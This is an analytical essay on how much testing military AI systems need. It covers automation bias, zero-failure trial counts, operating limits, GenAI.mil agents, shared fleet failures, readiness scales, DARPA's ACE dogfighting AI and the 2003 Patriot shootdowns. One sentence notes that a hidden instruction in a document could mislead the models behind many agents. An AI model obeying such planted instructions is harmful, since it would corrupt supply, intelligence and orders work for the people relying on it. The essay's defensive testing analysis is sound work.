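In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, but the pattern suggests that a little familiarity with AI can make a user less careful.

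In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the system was largely automatic and that its crews were trained to trust the software. Patriot used conventional software, so such failures can occur without machine learning.

An army can allow for analysts becoming less vigilant when it calculates how much testing a tool needs. Suppose 5 per cent of a tool's suggestions are wrong and the analyst catches 90 per cent of those. Then 0.5 per cent of all suggestions are wrong but approved. If habit reduces the analyst's catch rate to 30 per cent, that figure rises to 3.5 per cent. To bring it back to 0.5 per cent, the army would need a tool that is wrong no more than 0.71 per cent of the time. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes 418 trials without a failure,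 compared with 59 for an error rate of 5 per cent.

The analyst's catch rate therefore needs its own evidence. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, but it sets no minimum catch rate. Under the zero-failure rule, an analyst has to catch 29 wrong suggestions in a row to show a catch rate of at least 90 per cent. If 1 suggestion in 20 is wrong, as in service, the test needs about 580 suggestions to include 29 wrong ones. If the tool improves until only 1 in 100 is wrong, the test needs about 2,900.

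Testers could save time by planting errors more often, but analysts look harder for errors when they expect them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching simulated baggage images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. People checking a more accurate tool may therefore miss a larger share of its errors, and their catch rate may take longer to measure. Until an army has measured the catch rate under realistic conditions, it has little reason to give a system a lower index because a person approves its outputs.

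### Is it enough to match the present method?

Severity and control help determine how much evidence an army needs, but not how accurate the system must be. To set the required accuracy, officials can compare the system with the current way of doing the task, including the mistakes people make. DoD Manual 5000.100 requires each programme's test strategy to compare the new system with any related older ones.

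A fair comparison gives both methods the same cases and the same time. It should also test the tool together with the analysts who will use it. Suppose an army shows 1,000 images of civilian vehicles to analysts working as they do now, and to equally skilled analysts with the tool. It counts how many vehicles each group mistakes for missile launchers:

| | Correct with the tool | Wrong with the tool |
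|---|---|---|
| **Correct without the tool** | 950 | 10 |
| **Wrong without the tool** | 30 | 10 |

The tool halves the errors, from 40 to 20. Only the 40 images on which the groups differ help to show which method is better. If the methods were equally good, each of those images would be equally likely to favour either, and the tool would have about a 1 in 900 chance of a 30 to 10 split or better. The army would also have to compare how many real launchers each group missed, because a tool that never reported a launcher would make no errors on civilian vehicles.

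The case for accepting the tool is that it spares 30 vehicles and endangers 10. For a civilian, being killed by a familiar kind of mistake is no better than being killed by a new kind, and an army that accepts only a perfect machine will keep using a method that makes more errors. Waiting also does harm if the old method stays in use.

The argument against relying on the total is that it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose each of 100 air-defence batteries has a 1 per cent chance of misidentifying a friendly aircraft during a raid. If their crews err independently, the chance that ten or more batteries err in the same raid is less than one in a million. If all the batteries use one model that fails in the same conditions, all 100 may err together in 1 raid out of 100. The average is one battery per raid in both cases, but an air force could survive the scattered errors and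 be crippled by the shared ones. An enemy who discovers the conditions that cause the model to fail can also bring them about.

An unfamiliar error is sometimes easier to catch. If a model marks a shadow in a car park as a launcher, most analysts will reject it immediately, whereas they may repeat a colleague's plausible mistake. How unfamiliar an error is therefore matters less than whether every copy of a system will repeat it, whether an enemy can provoke it and whether someone will catch it. Matching the old method's average is a reasonable standard for the gearbox predictor if mechanics keep inspecting the gearboxes. That standard is too weak for the munition, whose errors may be impossible to stop, unless testers have also looked for failures that many copies would share.

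The baseline should also reflect how an army will use the tool. If analysts with the tool examine 5,000 civilian vehicles a day instead of 1,000, their daily errors will rise from 40 to 100, even though their error rate has halved.

In the example, testers should look most closely at the ten vehicles that only the analysts with the tool got wrong. If the ten have nothing in common, the army may reasonably accept these mistakes because the tool prevents 30 others. But if all ten are trucks with ladders on their roofs, the tool may mark every such truck in the theatre as a launcher, and testers should run their next trials on trucks with ladders.

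## How do the range of tasks and the number fielded change the testing needed?

If an army's tool mistakes trucks with ladders for missile launchers, the army can retrain the tool or stop using it where such trucks are common. The second option narrows the tool's operating conditions, which are the stated range of environments, tasks and threats in which it has to work, so testers no longer need evidence from the excluded places.

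Limiting where and when a system is used can greatly reduce the testing it needs. Testing the earlier recogniser in all 96 combinations of conditions took 5,664 trials. If the army used it only in deserts and towns, and only by day, there would be 24 combinations (two terrains, four kinds of concealment and three kinds of weather), and testing would take 1,416 trials. The army can't exclude netting or smoke in the same way, because the enemy chooses the concealment.

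### Enforcing the limits

The saving is real only if units keep to the limits. Suppose one in five attempts to use the recogniser falls outside them, perhaps because patrols want it at night. Testers have shown that it fails no more than 5 per cent of the time inside the limits, but outside them it might fail every time. If nothing stops the patrols, the overall failure rate could be as high as

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.24

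Now suppose a software lock reads the time and the satellite position, and blocks 95 per cent of the attempts outside the limits. The recogniser then runs in 81 per cent of all attempts, and only 1 in 81 of those uses is outside the limits. The failure rate is at most

(0.80 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1) / 0.81 = 0.062

Showing that the lock blocks at least 95 per cent of such attempts takes another 59 trials. The total is 1,475, still about a quarter of the original number.

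Like the runtime monitors described earlier, a lock works only for conditions that are easy to check, such as the time, or the location if the enemy isn't jamming the satellite signal. A limit on using the system against unfamiliar camouflage depends on people following an instruction, and a unit under attack with no other tool has good reason to ignore it.

Testers therefore also need to know what happens when a system goes beyond its limits. US Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do outside those limits. Test organisations also have to support safeguards in the field, such as automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version.

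Narrow limits are also a military weakness, because an enemy who learns that the recogniser doesn't run at night will move at night. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires national security AI to be robust, which it defines to include performance "outside intended operating conditions". An army could partly meet this requirement with a smaller set of trials beyond the limits, to check that the recogniser gets worse gradually or shuts down instead of giving confident wrong answers.

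### From one task to almost any task

Project Maven began with a narrow job, analysing video from drones. According to the National Academies committee, the Maven team searched the Pentagon's databases for units that had already asked for help with this job, and matched commercial software to their requests. The team then tested each model on its own, in an integration laboratory, and in live flights. Users accepted a model once they and the team agreed that it performed adequately under operational conditions compared with the existing method. They could agree because they knew what the job was and how well people already did it.

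A general-purpose language model does not have such a clearly defined job. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they could use it for research, formatting documents and analysing video or imagery, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon taps Google Gemini, launches new site to boost AI use* (2025). Users can also build agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps. Building one requires no coding experience, and users can share it with colleagues for immediate use, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*.

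By July 2026, the portal had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Testing 100,000 agents at 59 trials each would take 5.9 million trials, even if each agent did only one task under one set of conditions. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* also points out that vendors can use "agent" for anything from a simple script to a fully autonomous decision-support system, which makes a standard test hard to write.

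The uses of GenAI.mil are also spreading. DefenseScoop (2026) quoted an official who told a short-staffed team to use it for a report to Congress and described the workforce as "pressurized to use it". In May 2026, the Pentagon set up a task force to bring the service into live missions and battlefield decisions (Collins, 2026). A model's success at formatting documents is very weak evidence that it will help a commander in battle.

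### Which rules cover GenAI.mil?

The Pentagon does not appear to have lifted Manual 5000.101's exclusion of reinforcement learning and generative AI. It has clearly applied a security check to GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal in August 2026, all three had cleared Impact Level 5, which allows a computing environment to store and process sensitive unclassified data. A model running in such an environment can still make mistakes, such as miscounting a unit's ammunition.

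In published security guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies advise organisations to introduce AI agents in stages, continuously reassess the threats, monitor the agents and keep them under human oversight. That advice suits systems whose tasks nobody can list in advance, but it doesn't specify how accurate an agent has to be.

The defence act for 2026 requires a Pentagon team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives the deadline as June 2027 and lists performance standards and testing procedures among the framework's contents. GenAI.mil will have been open for 18 months by then. In June 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon and the intelligence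 agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods for national security AI. Some of these methods may remain classified.

### Testing when nobody can list the tasks

Testers can still use records of use to estimate how many requests their tests will miss. Suppose they sort 1,000 randomly chosen requests by task and find 120 tasks that occur only once. The chance that the next request is for a task absent from the sample is then about 120/1,000, or 12 per cent, according to a standard estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's. Even if the model passes a test of every task in the sample, about 12 per cent of later requests will be for untested tasks. The estimate holds only if people keep making the same kinds of request, which is unlikely when a war starts.

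Testing each task also takes longer than testing an image recogniser, because experts must check many of the answers. To show a reliability of 0.99 on one task with 95 per cent confidence, experts would have to check 299 answers and find no errors. At ten minutes an answer, that would take about 50 hours. An army could do this for its 20 most important tasks, which would take about 1,000 hours, but not for 100,000 agents.

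Another approach is to limit what an agent can do instead of what people can ask of it. If an agent has permission to read a supply database but not to change it, engineers can check that restriction without predicting users' requests. They can use permissions to rule out whole classes of harm, such as canceling a fuel delivery, and test the permitted actions more thoroughly. Permissions can't prevent bad advice, so the agent's advice on important matters still needs separate trials.

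### How the number of missions changes the arithmetic

A system that is used more often has more chances to fail. Suppose a supply drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing into people on each mission. Over 2,000 missions, a force should expect 0.2 such crashes, and has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. Over 100,000 missions, it should expect 10.

Under the zero-failure rule, showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 trials, whatever the number of missions. But if commanders will tolerate only 0.2 expected crashes over 100,000 missions, they need a rate of 1 in 500,000:

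| Missions | Crashes tolerated, on average | Failure rate required | Trials without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 500,000 | 1,500,000 |

In general, the number of trials needed is about three times the number of missions, divided by the number of crashes tolerated. A force that tolerates an average of 0.2 crashes across all its missions therefore needs about 15 times as many trials as missions.

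Officials have to judge whether to tolerate more failures as the number of missions grows. If each drone mission replaces a truck journey on which drivers might die, 50 times as many missions save 50 times as many drivers, so it is reasonable to judge the drone by its failure rate. But a single mistaken attack on a neutral country's aircraft could widen a war, and flying more missions doesn't make more such mistakes tolerable. Officials have to limit the total number of these mistakes, so the rate per mission has to fall as the fleet flies more missions.

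A large fleet also makes testing cheaper per unit. At $100 a trial, 30,000 trials cost $3 million, which is $30,000 per drone in a fleet of 100 but $300 per drone in a fleet of 10,000.

American drone fleets may soon grow sharply. The Pentagon asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million in 2026 to $55 billion in 2027. The group develops, tests and fields large numbers of drones. At a hearing in May, according to The Cipher Brief, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that its directive on autonomous weapons "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive needed updating.

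### Why identical models have worse days

Shared failures can cripple a force, as in the earlier example of the air-defence batteries, and they can also stay hidden for a long time. Suppose two fleets each have 500 drones, and every drone flies one mission a day for 200 days. Each fleet flies 100,000 missions, with an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. In the first fleet, the drones fail independently, perhaps because of worn parts. In the second, every drone carries the same model, which fails only in a rare condition that affects the whole fleet on 1 day in 10,000.

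| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures in 200 days | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no failures at all | less than 0.01% | 98% |
| Chance of a day with five or more failures | less than 1 in a million | 2% |
| Number of drones that fail on such a day | almost always 5 | 500 |

The fleet with the shared weakness will probably have a perfect record for all 200 days. Its commanders may trust it more than the other fleet, although only the first could lose every drone at once.

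The shared weakness also changes how testers should count trials. If they fly all 500 drones on 60 days without a failure, they complete 30,000 missions but only 60 independent trials, because the triggering condition either occurs on a given day or doesn't. They can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the condition occurs on no more than about 5 per cent of days. To show by waiting that it occurs on no more than 1 day in 10,000 would take 30,000 days, or 82 years.

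Testers can look for faults shared across a fleet of drones by deliberately creating likely causes, such as snow, jamming, a wrong clock setting or a faulty map update. A few drones in each condition may be enough, because every copy of a model gives the same answer to the same input. Testers need many drones to find independent faults, but if they only add drones as the fleet grows, without testing many conditions, they will miss the shared ones.

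An air force can also limit its losses on the worst day by giving half the fleet a different AI model. This roughly doubles the testing, and the two models may still fail together, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

The agents on GenAI.mil rely on a few underlying models, although they look more varied than a fleet of identical drones. If a hidden instruction in a document can mislead one of those models, it may mislead agents that plan supplies, summarise intelligence and draft orders. Testers who examined each agent separately could mistake one weakness for dozens of unrelated ones.

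A shared cause of failure can also be non-technical. In early 2026, after a dispute over restrictions on military use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems. Units that relied on Anthropic's Claude all faced that order at once, though Vincent reported in August that a federal judge had ruled the Pentagon's actions illegal. Trials of a model's accuracy can't reveal how much a unit depends on it, but testers can check whether the unit can still do its mission with the model switched off.

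### Swarms and linked systems

Units working together can behave in ways that none of them does alone, which engineers call emergent behaviour. Suppose, for example, that drones fly in a line and each tries to stay 10 metres behind the one ahead. When the leader slows, the gap behind it shrinks by 1 metre. Each drone reacts slightly too late, so each later gap shrinks 1.1 times as much as the one in front of it.

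When testers fly two drones, the gap between them shrinks by 1 metre, which is harmless. With ten drones, the last gap shrinks by 1.1⁸, or 2.1 metres, which still looks safe. With 27 drones, each working exactly as it did in the smaller tests, the last gap would have to shrink by 1.1²⁵, or 10.8 metres. That is more than the whole gap, so the last drone hits the one ahead.

Engineers could predict this collision by measuring how much each gap shrinks, instead of only checking whether the drones collide. The prediction is less reliable for a learned controller, because the drones may react differently to gaps they have never encountered. Engineers would then need to fly or simulate larger groups. The number of pairs that could interact also grows faster than the number of drones, since 10 drones form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950.

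Software agents can interact just as badly. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be a missile launcher or not, and a report based on a drone image raises the probability of a launcher to 70 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 84 per cent. If two agents summarise the same image and a third treats their summaries as independent, it will also calculate 84 per cent, though the right figure is still 70. If the army attacks only above 80 per cent, this double counting could lead to an attack. Testing each agent alone might not reveal the error, because each summary may be accurate and the third agent's arithmetic correct.

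In its AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026) announced Swarm Forge, a competition to test and expand new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network, which would develop agents for tasks from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the US military's revised targeting doctrine expects AI to corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms. That works only if the data are independent. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and the Pentagon maintains that a human is always involved in critical decisions. But a person who sees two reports that appear separate can't correct an error they share unless the network shows where each one came from.

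Testing the complete chain catches such errors more directly. With 59 successful trials, testers can show that a chain of agents is right at least 95 per cent of the time, however many agents it contains. But people can connect agents in many ways. A network with four stages and ten interchangeable agents for each has 10,000 possible chains, which would need 590,000 trials. An army can reduce the number by approving only a few chains and blocking the rest, just as it restricts a recogniser to deserts and towns.

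Manual 5000.101 already requires testers to consider each model in a system as well as the combined results, and to record unexpected or emergent behaviour. The National Academies committee recommended dedicated "sandbox environments", where testers can try systems in realistic settings and assess the risks of connecting them to other systems.

### Cheap systems in large numbers

Fielding many units can also reduce the testing each one needs. Suppose a commander sends ten cheap drones against ten parked tanks and needs to destroy at least five. If each drone succeeds 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the commander has a 95 per cent chance of success. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a drone is at least 70 per cent reliable takes nine successful tests in a row, compared with 59 for a single weapon that has to succeed 95 per cent of the time.

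The argument fails if the drones share a weakness, because all ten may miss together 30 per cent of the time. It also applies only to failures that waste a drone. If each drone has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle instead, sending ten raises the chance of hitting at least one to nearly 10 per cent. An army can therefore accept more misses from a cheap drone, but it needs stronger evidence that the drone won't attack the wrong target.

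Systems fielded in large numbers also produce evidence faster. A fleet of 500 drones that each fly one mission a day completes 30,000 missions in 60 days, while a test range running 20 trials a day would need more than four years. Real missions also involve real enemies, whose tactics testers can only imitate. But field use is a poor way to discover dangerous faults, because some of the people harmed by failures, including civilians, never agreed to take part in a trial.

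Missions count as trials only if the force finds out how they ended. Suppose 700 of 1,000 attack drones confirm a hit and 300 send nothing after launch. The enemy may have jammed the radio links of drones that then hit their targets, or the model may have flown them into the ground, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent. Filming each attack from a second drone would narrow that estimate. Units also need a way to share what they learn, since a fault that looks like bad luck to one unit may be obvious when twenty units combine their reports. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

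## How does the readiness of the technology and its operators change the testing needed?

Units can report faults from the field only after officials have decided that a system is ready for it. Before then, officials often describe its progress with technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA developed and the US Department of Defense adopted. The level helps testers decide what kind of test to run next. For the vehicle recogniser, the steps might look like this:

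| Level | What the developers have shown | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Basic principles and a possible use | Analysis and small experiments |
| 3 | The critical function can work | Trials on a few stored images |
| 4 | The components work in a laboratory | Trials on larger sets of stored images |
| 5 | The components work in a relevant environment | Images from a real sensor on a test range |
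| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | Flights over camouflaged vehicles on a range |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | Field trials with a military unit |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | Full developmental and operational testing |
| 9 | The system succeeds in real missions | Monitoring in service |

Testing too much too early wastes money. If developers run 2,995 trials on a level 4 recogniser to show a reliability of 0.999, they will have to repeat them after they retrain it. At level 4 they only need to decide whether to continue, and a few dozen trials may be enough to reject a hopeless design. But fielding a system on evidence from an earlier stage, such as laboratory results, is more dangerous than testing too much early on.

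Even level 9 guarantees less than it seems to, because a system can reach it without ever having worked outside the desert.

### A scale that goes down as well as up

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to models that learn from data. It adds a level 0 for theoretical work and specifies the data, tests and reviewers each level needs. At level 4, developers have to demonstrate the model on real data that represent its intended use. At level 6, they check it on data from different sources and on inputs designed to fool it. At level 7, they connect it to the rest of the system and run the scenarios in which failure would matter most. Level 8 includes running the model in shadow mode, in which it processes live data but nobody acts on its outputs. At level 9, the team monitors the model and the data it receives.

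Lavin and colleagues expect parts of a project to move back down the scale, a move they call a switchback. A model that drops from level 5 to level 3 must pass each level's tests and reviews again, so retraining it on more data is not enough. Any change to a model in service sends the changed part back to level 7 or lower. The rest of the project can continue, but a system's level is that of its least mature part.

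The evidence offered for the scale is a set of examples from fields such as medicine, manufacturing and space science. These show that teams can use it, but not that they built better systems than similar teams that didn't. It is unclear whether any armed force has adopted the scale. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes it as one of several alternatives and proposes another for autonomous systems in space.

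### Why a model can drop several levels in a new theatre

Suppose an army has used a radar recogniser successfully in the desert for a year, so it is at level 9. The army now wants to use it in northern Norway in winter. The radar and the aircraft carrying it may need cold-weather trials, but engineers understand fairly well how cold affects them.

The recogniser's new level depends on what the army knows about its performance in snow. If the army already has enough radar images of vehicles in snow, and the recogniser does well on them, the recogniser could restart at level 8. Testers would run it in shadow mode in Norway and compare its answers with the vehicles that were there. If the recogniser does badly and developers retrain it, it returns to level 7 or lower. If the army has no real winter images, the recogniser returns to level 4, where developers have to collect them.

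The drop can add a lot of testing. In the earlier example with 96 combinations of conditions, adding snow as a fifth terrain would mean 24 more combinations and 1,416 more trials.

Lavin and colleagues describe a similar problem in a NASA project that uses cameras to find meteors. After the project expanded to Australia and New Zealand, its model mistook fireflies and other insects for meteors. The team had to monitor for such local differences even though the model's task had not changed.

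### Human readiness levels

Human readiness levels match the technology readiness levels one for one, so that developers consider users while they can still change the design. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022), the American National Standards Institute approved the human readiness scale as a standard in September 2021. The laboratory also described an Army system that was not ready for human use. Its developers had not required that a soldier be able to carry it or considered its users' mental and physical capabilities.

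A draft of the standard, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), explains what developers must show at each level. The main steps for testers are:

- **Level 5:** People outside the design team try prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission. Developers should bring in users who resemble the intended ones by this point at the latest.
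- **Level 6:** Representative users try a working prototype in a realistic simulation or a real environment, and testers measure their performance objectively. The design for human use is essentially finished.
- **Level 7:** Users try the final development version in an operational environment, across the full range of tasks.
- **Level 8:** Users show that they can do the mission with the production version, before full-rate production.
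- **Level 9:** The intended users operate the system in service, while specialists monitor their performance and analyse errors and accidents.

The draft also rates the risk to a programme when human readiness lags behind the technology. Up to technology level 5, a lag of one level is a medium risk and a lag of two is a high risk. At technology level 9, a lag of one level is a high risk and a lag of two is very high. The risk is greater at later stages partly because changes cost more. The draft cites estimates from the 1990s that changing a system costs up to 60 to 100 times more once the design is final.

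The Department of Defense was adopting the standard in 2025, according to *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025).

### A mature model with untrained users

Suppose a tool that finds missile launchers has reached technology level 8 but only human readiness level 5. It finds 95 per cent of launchers, and analysts examine only what it marks. The analysts haven't trained with the tool and find its display confusing, so they accept only 70 per cent of its correct alerts. Together, the tool and the analysts find 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5 per cent, of launchers, which is below the 80 per cent the army requires.

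| | Tool finds | Analysts accept | Together they find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| With a better model | 99% | 70% | 69.3% |
| With a perfect model | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| With trained analysts | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

More accuracy tests can't change the decision, because even a perfect model wouldn't meet the requirement. The army needs to train the analysts, perhaps simplify the display, and test the analysts and the tool together.

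In that test, the number of analysts matters as well as the number of images. If one analyst reviews 590 alerts, testers learn a lot about that analyst but little about the others. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of trained analysts can meet a standard, testers need 29 randomly chosen analysts to all meet it. If the army can spare only five and all of them succeed, testers can claim with the same confidence only that at least 55 per cent of trained analysts can meet the standard.

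The analysts also need the same training they would receive in service. If they get less, they may fail from lack of practice, and testers could blame the design. Analysts who get extra training may succeed where ordinary analysts would not.

### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) to test whether an AI could fly a fighter in a dogfight and whether pilots would trust it. In the programme's 2020 AlphaDogfight contest, an AI trained by trial and reward beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, according to the National Academies committee. By the zero-failure rule, five straight wins support a win rate of at least 55 per cent, but only against that pilot in that simulator. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the AI had also not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

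In early December 2022, developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and made several flights over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023, the X-62A had made 21 test flights for the programme, and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. The team sometimes uploaded new software during flights, according to Defense News (2024).

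These changes helped the team improve the AI quickly, but they limit what testers can conclude about its reliability from the flights. If one version had flown all 21 times without a failure, testers could claim a reliability of at least 0.87 with 95 per cent confidence. If only the last three flights had used the final version, they could claim a reliability of only 0.37 for it, unless they could show that the changes did not affect the earlier results.

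In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved to offensive ones and finished with the aircraft flying nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to MeriTalk. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have had to act well before then.

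The leaders of the ACE programme declined to tell reporters how often the AI won. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told Defense News that the purpose was to show that the AI could be tested safely in air combat. The published results therefore support further testing but are not evidence that the AI would win a real fight.

DARPA's *ACE* page lists more demonstrations in 2024. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit developed under ACE. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can take control with a switch. A successor programme will use several of these aircraft to test combat beyond visual range. Its outgoing manager said many hard questions remain about the AI's performance and trustworthiness in such combat.

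### Did test pilots switch off the AI?

Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, said that test pilots had switched off a DARPA dogfighting AI when it tried many of the new manoeuvres that had excited its developers in simulation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reported his account without naming ACE. He almost certainly meant that programme, because he described an AI that beat a human in simulation and then flew a real aircraft with a safety pilot.

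Wallin's account is second-hand, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* seems to contradict it, saying that the safety pilots never needed to take over. Both could be right if pilots switched off the AI on early flights but not in the later dogfights, or if they did so as a precaution.

If Wallin is right, the next test should take into account why the pilots stopped the AI's manoeuvres. Developers need to change the AI if the manoeuvres were dangerous, but if they were safe and only unfamiliar, pilots may instead need training or a display of what the AI is about to do. Testers could replay each interrupted manoeuvre in a simulator, from the same speed and position, to see whether it would have broken a safety limit, though the results would be only as reliable as the simulator.

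Wallin concluded that developers should involve operators long before operational testing. Test pilots can identify problems early, but they are unusually experienced, so their reactions may not match those of ordinary squadron pilots. To reach the higher human readiness levels, the system would have to work with those pilots too.

### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which was automated but did not learn from data, had been in service for about 20 years when it shot down the two friendly aircraft in Iraq. It met the definition of technology readiness level 9.

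US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado, which the system classified as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18, which it classified as a ballistic missile.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. Patriot's classification criteria were broad enough to cover radar-homing missiles from around the world, not just Iraq's. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for another identification signal, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The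 battery's crew had trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry said the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley put the time at less than ten seconds. A crew might be able to contact another unit in a minute, but probably not in ten seconds. Testers would need to know which figure is right before relying on a human check.

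The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but found that its automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles. If Patriot had classified 99.99 per cent of those sorties correctly, it would still have mistaken about four aircraft for missiles. With the nine real missiles, that makes 13 alerts, nearly a third of them false. A crew that had practised only against real missiles would be poorly prepared for that many false alerts.

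The board found that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many exercises before these failures. Hawley reported that operational tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army assumed that operators could compensate for the errors, and nobody tested that assumption. Testers could have done so by showing crews many friendly aircraft, a few of them wrongly labelled as missiles, and counting how many the crews fired on.

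The Army's inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. But when the Army tested new Patriot software a few years later, Hawley found that crews had completed their training events without reaching the required performance. Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still too frequent in the test. Hawley warned that the Army could not properly judge the new software or the new command arrangements it was trying out because the crews were poorly prepared. In its report for 2013, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, still found Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

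### What neither scale measures

Neither scale gives a failure rate. A system could reach level 9 on the technology scale after a few successful missions and still fail once in every 20 uses. Testers still have to calculate the number of trials from the reliability they need.

The human readiness scale also excludes the physical and mental state of the people on duty. Hawley found that the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key Patriot positions, which could happen no matter how well engineers had designed the system for its users. An army therefore has to check its crews regularly as well as test the system. The Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on complex scenarios with surprises, and the same scenarios could also be used to check the crews.

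A high readiness level for one system also does not cover the other equipment that system depends on. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had poor links to other units and received no identification signal from the aircraft. To find such problems, testers have to run the battery with its normal communications and friendly aircraft overhead, then repeat the trial with some radios and transponders switched off.

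## How much testing can be given up when a system is needed urgently?

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had gone to war before its communications equipment arrived. Commanders accept such gaps because the enemy does harm while they wait, and they may accept gaps in testing for the same reason. The right decision depends on how much harm the delay would do and what the test is likely to find.

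A test before fielding is worth its delay if

chance of a serious flaw × chance that the test finds it × loss avoided > cost of waiting per month × months of delay

Suppose an army has a new AI-enabled air-defence system that protects its bases from drones. All the figures in this example are imaginary. There is a 20 per cent chance that the system has a flaw that will eventually make it shoot down a transport aircraft with 90 people on board. A three-month test has a 70 per cent chance of finding the flaw, so it saves an average of

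0.2 × 0.7 × 90 = 12.6 lives

During those three months, drones kill 4 people a month whom the system would have saved, so the delay results in 12 deaths. The test is barely worth running. If drones kill 8 such people a month, the delay results in 24 deaths and the test is no longer worth running.

The army does not have to choose between three months of testing and none. Suppose the first month of tests, which looks for the most obvious flaws, has a 50 per cent chance of finding this one:

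| | One-month test | Three-month test |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by the test | 9 | 12.6 |
| Lives lost by waiting, at 4 a month | 4 | 12 |
| Lives lost by waiting, at 8 a month | 8 | 24 |

At either rate, the one-month test saves more lives than the delay loses. Even at 4 deaths a month, it is better than the three-month test, because the last two months of testing save another 3.6 lives but the added delay loses 8. In this example, urgency is a reason to shorten the test and to start with the trials most likely to reveal a deadly flaw, but not to skip testing.

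The calculation treats all deaths alike. Officials who think it worse to kill their own people than to fail to protect them would give the 90 deaths more weight.

### Limited and reversible fielding

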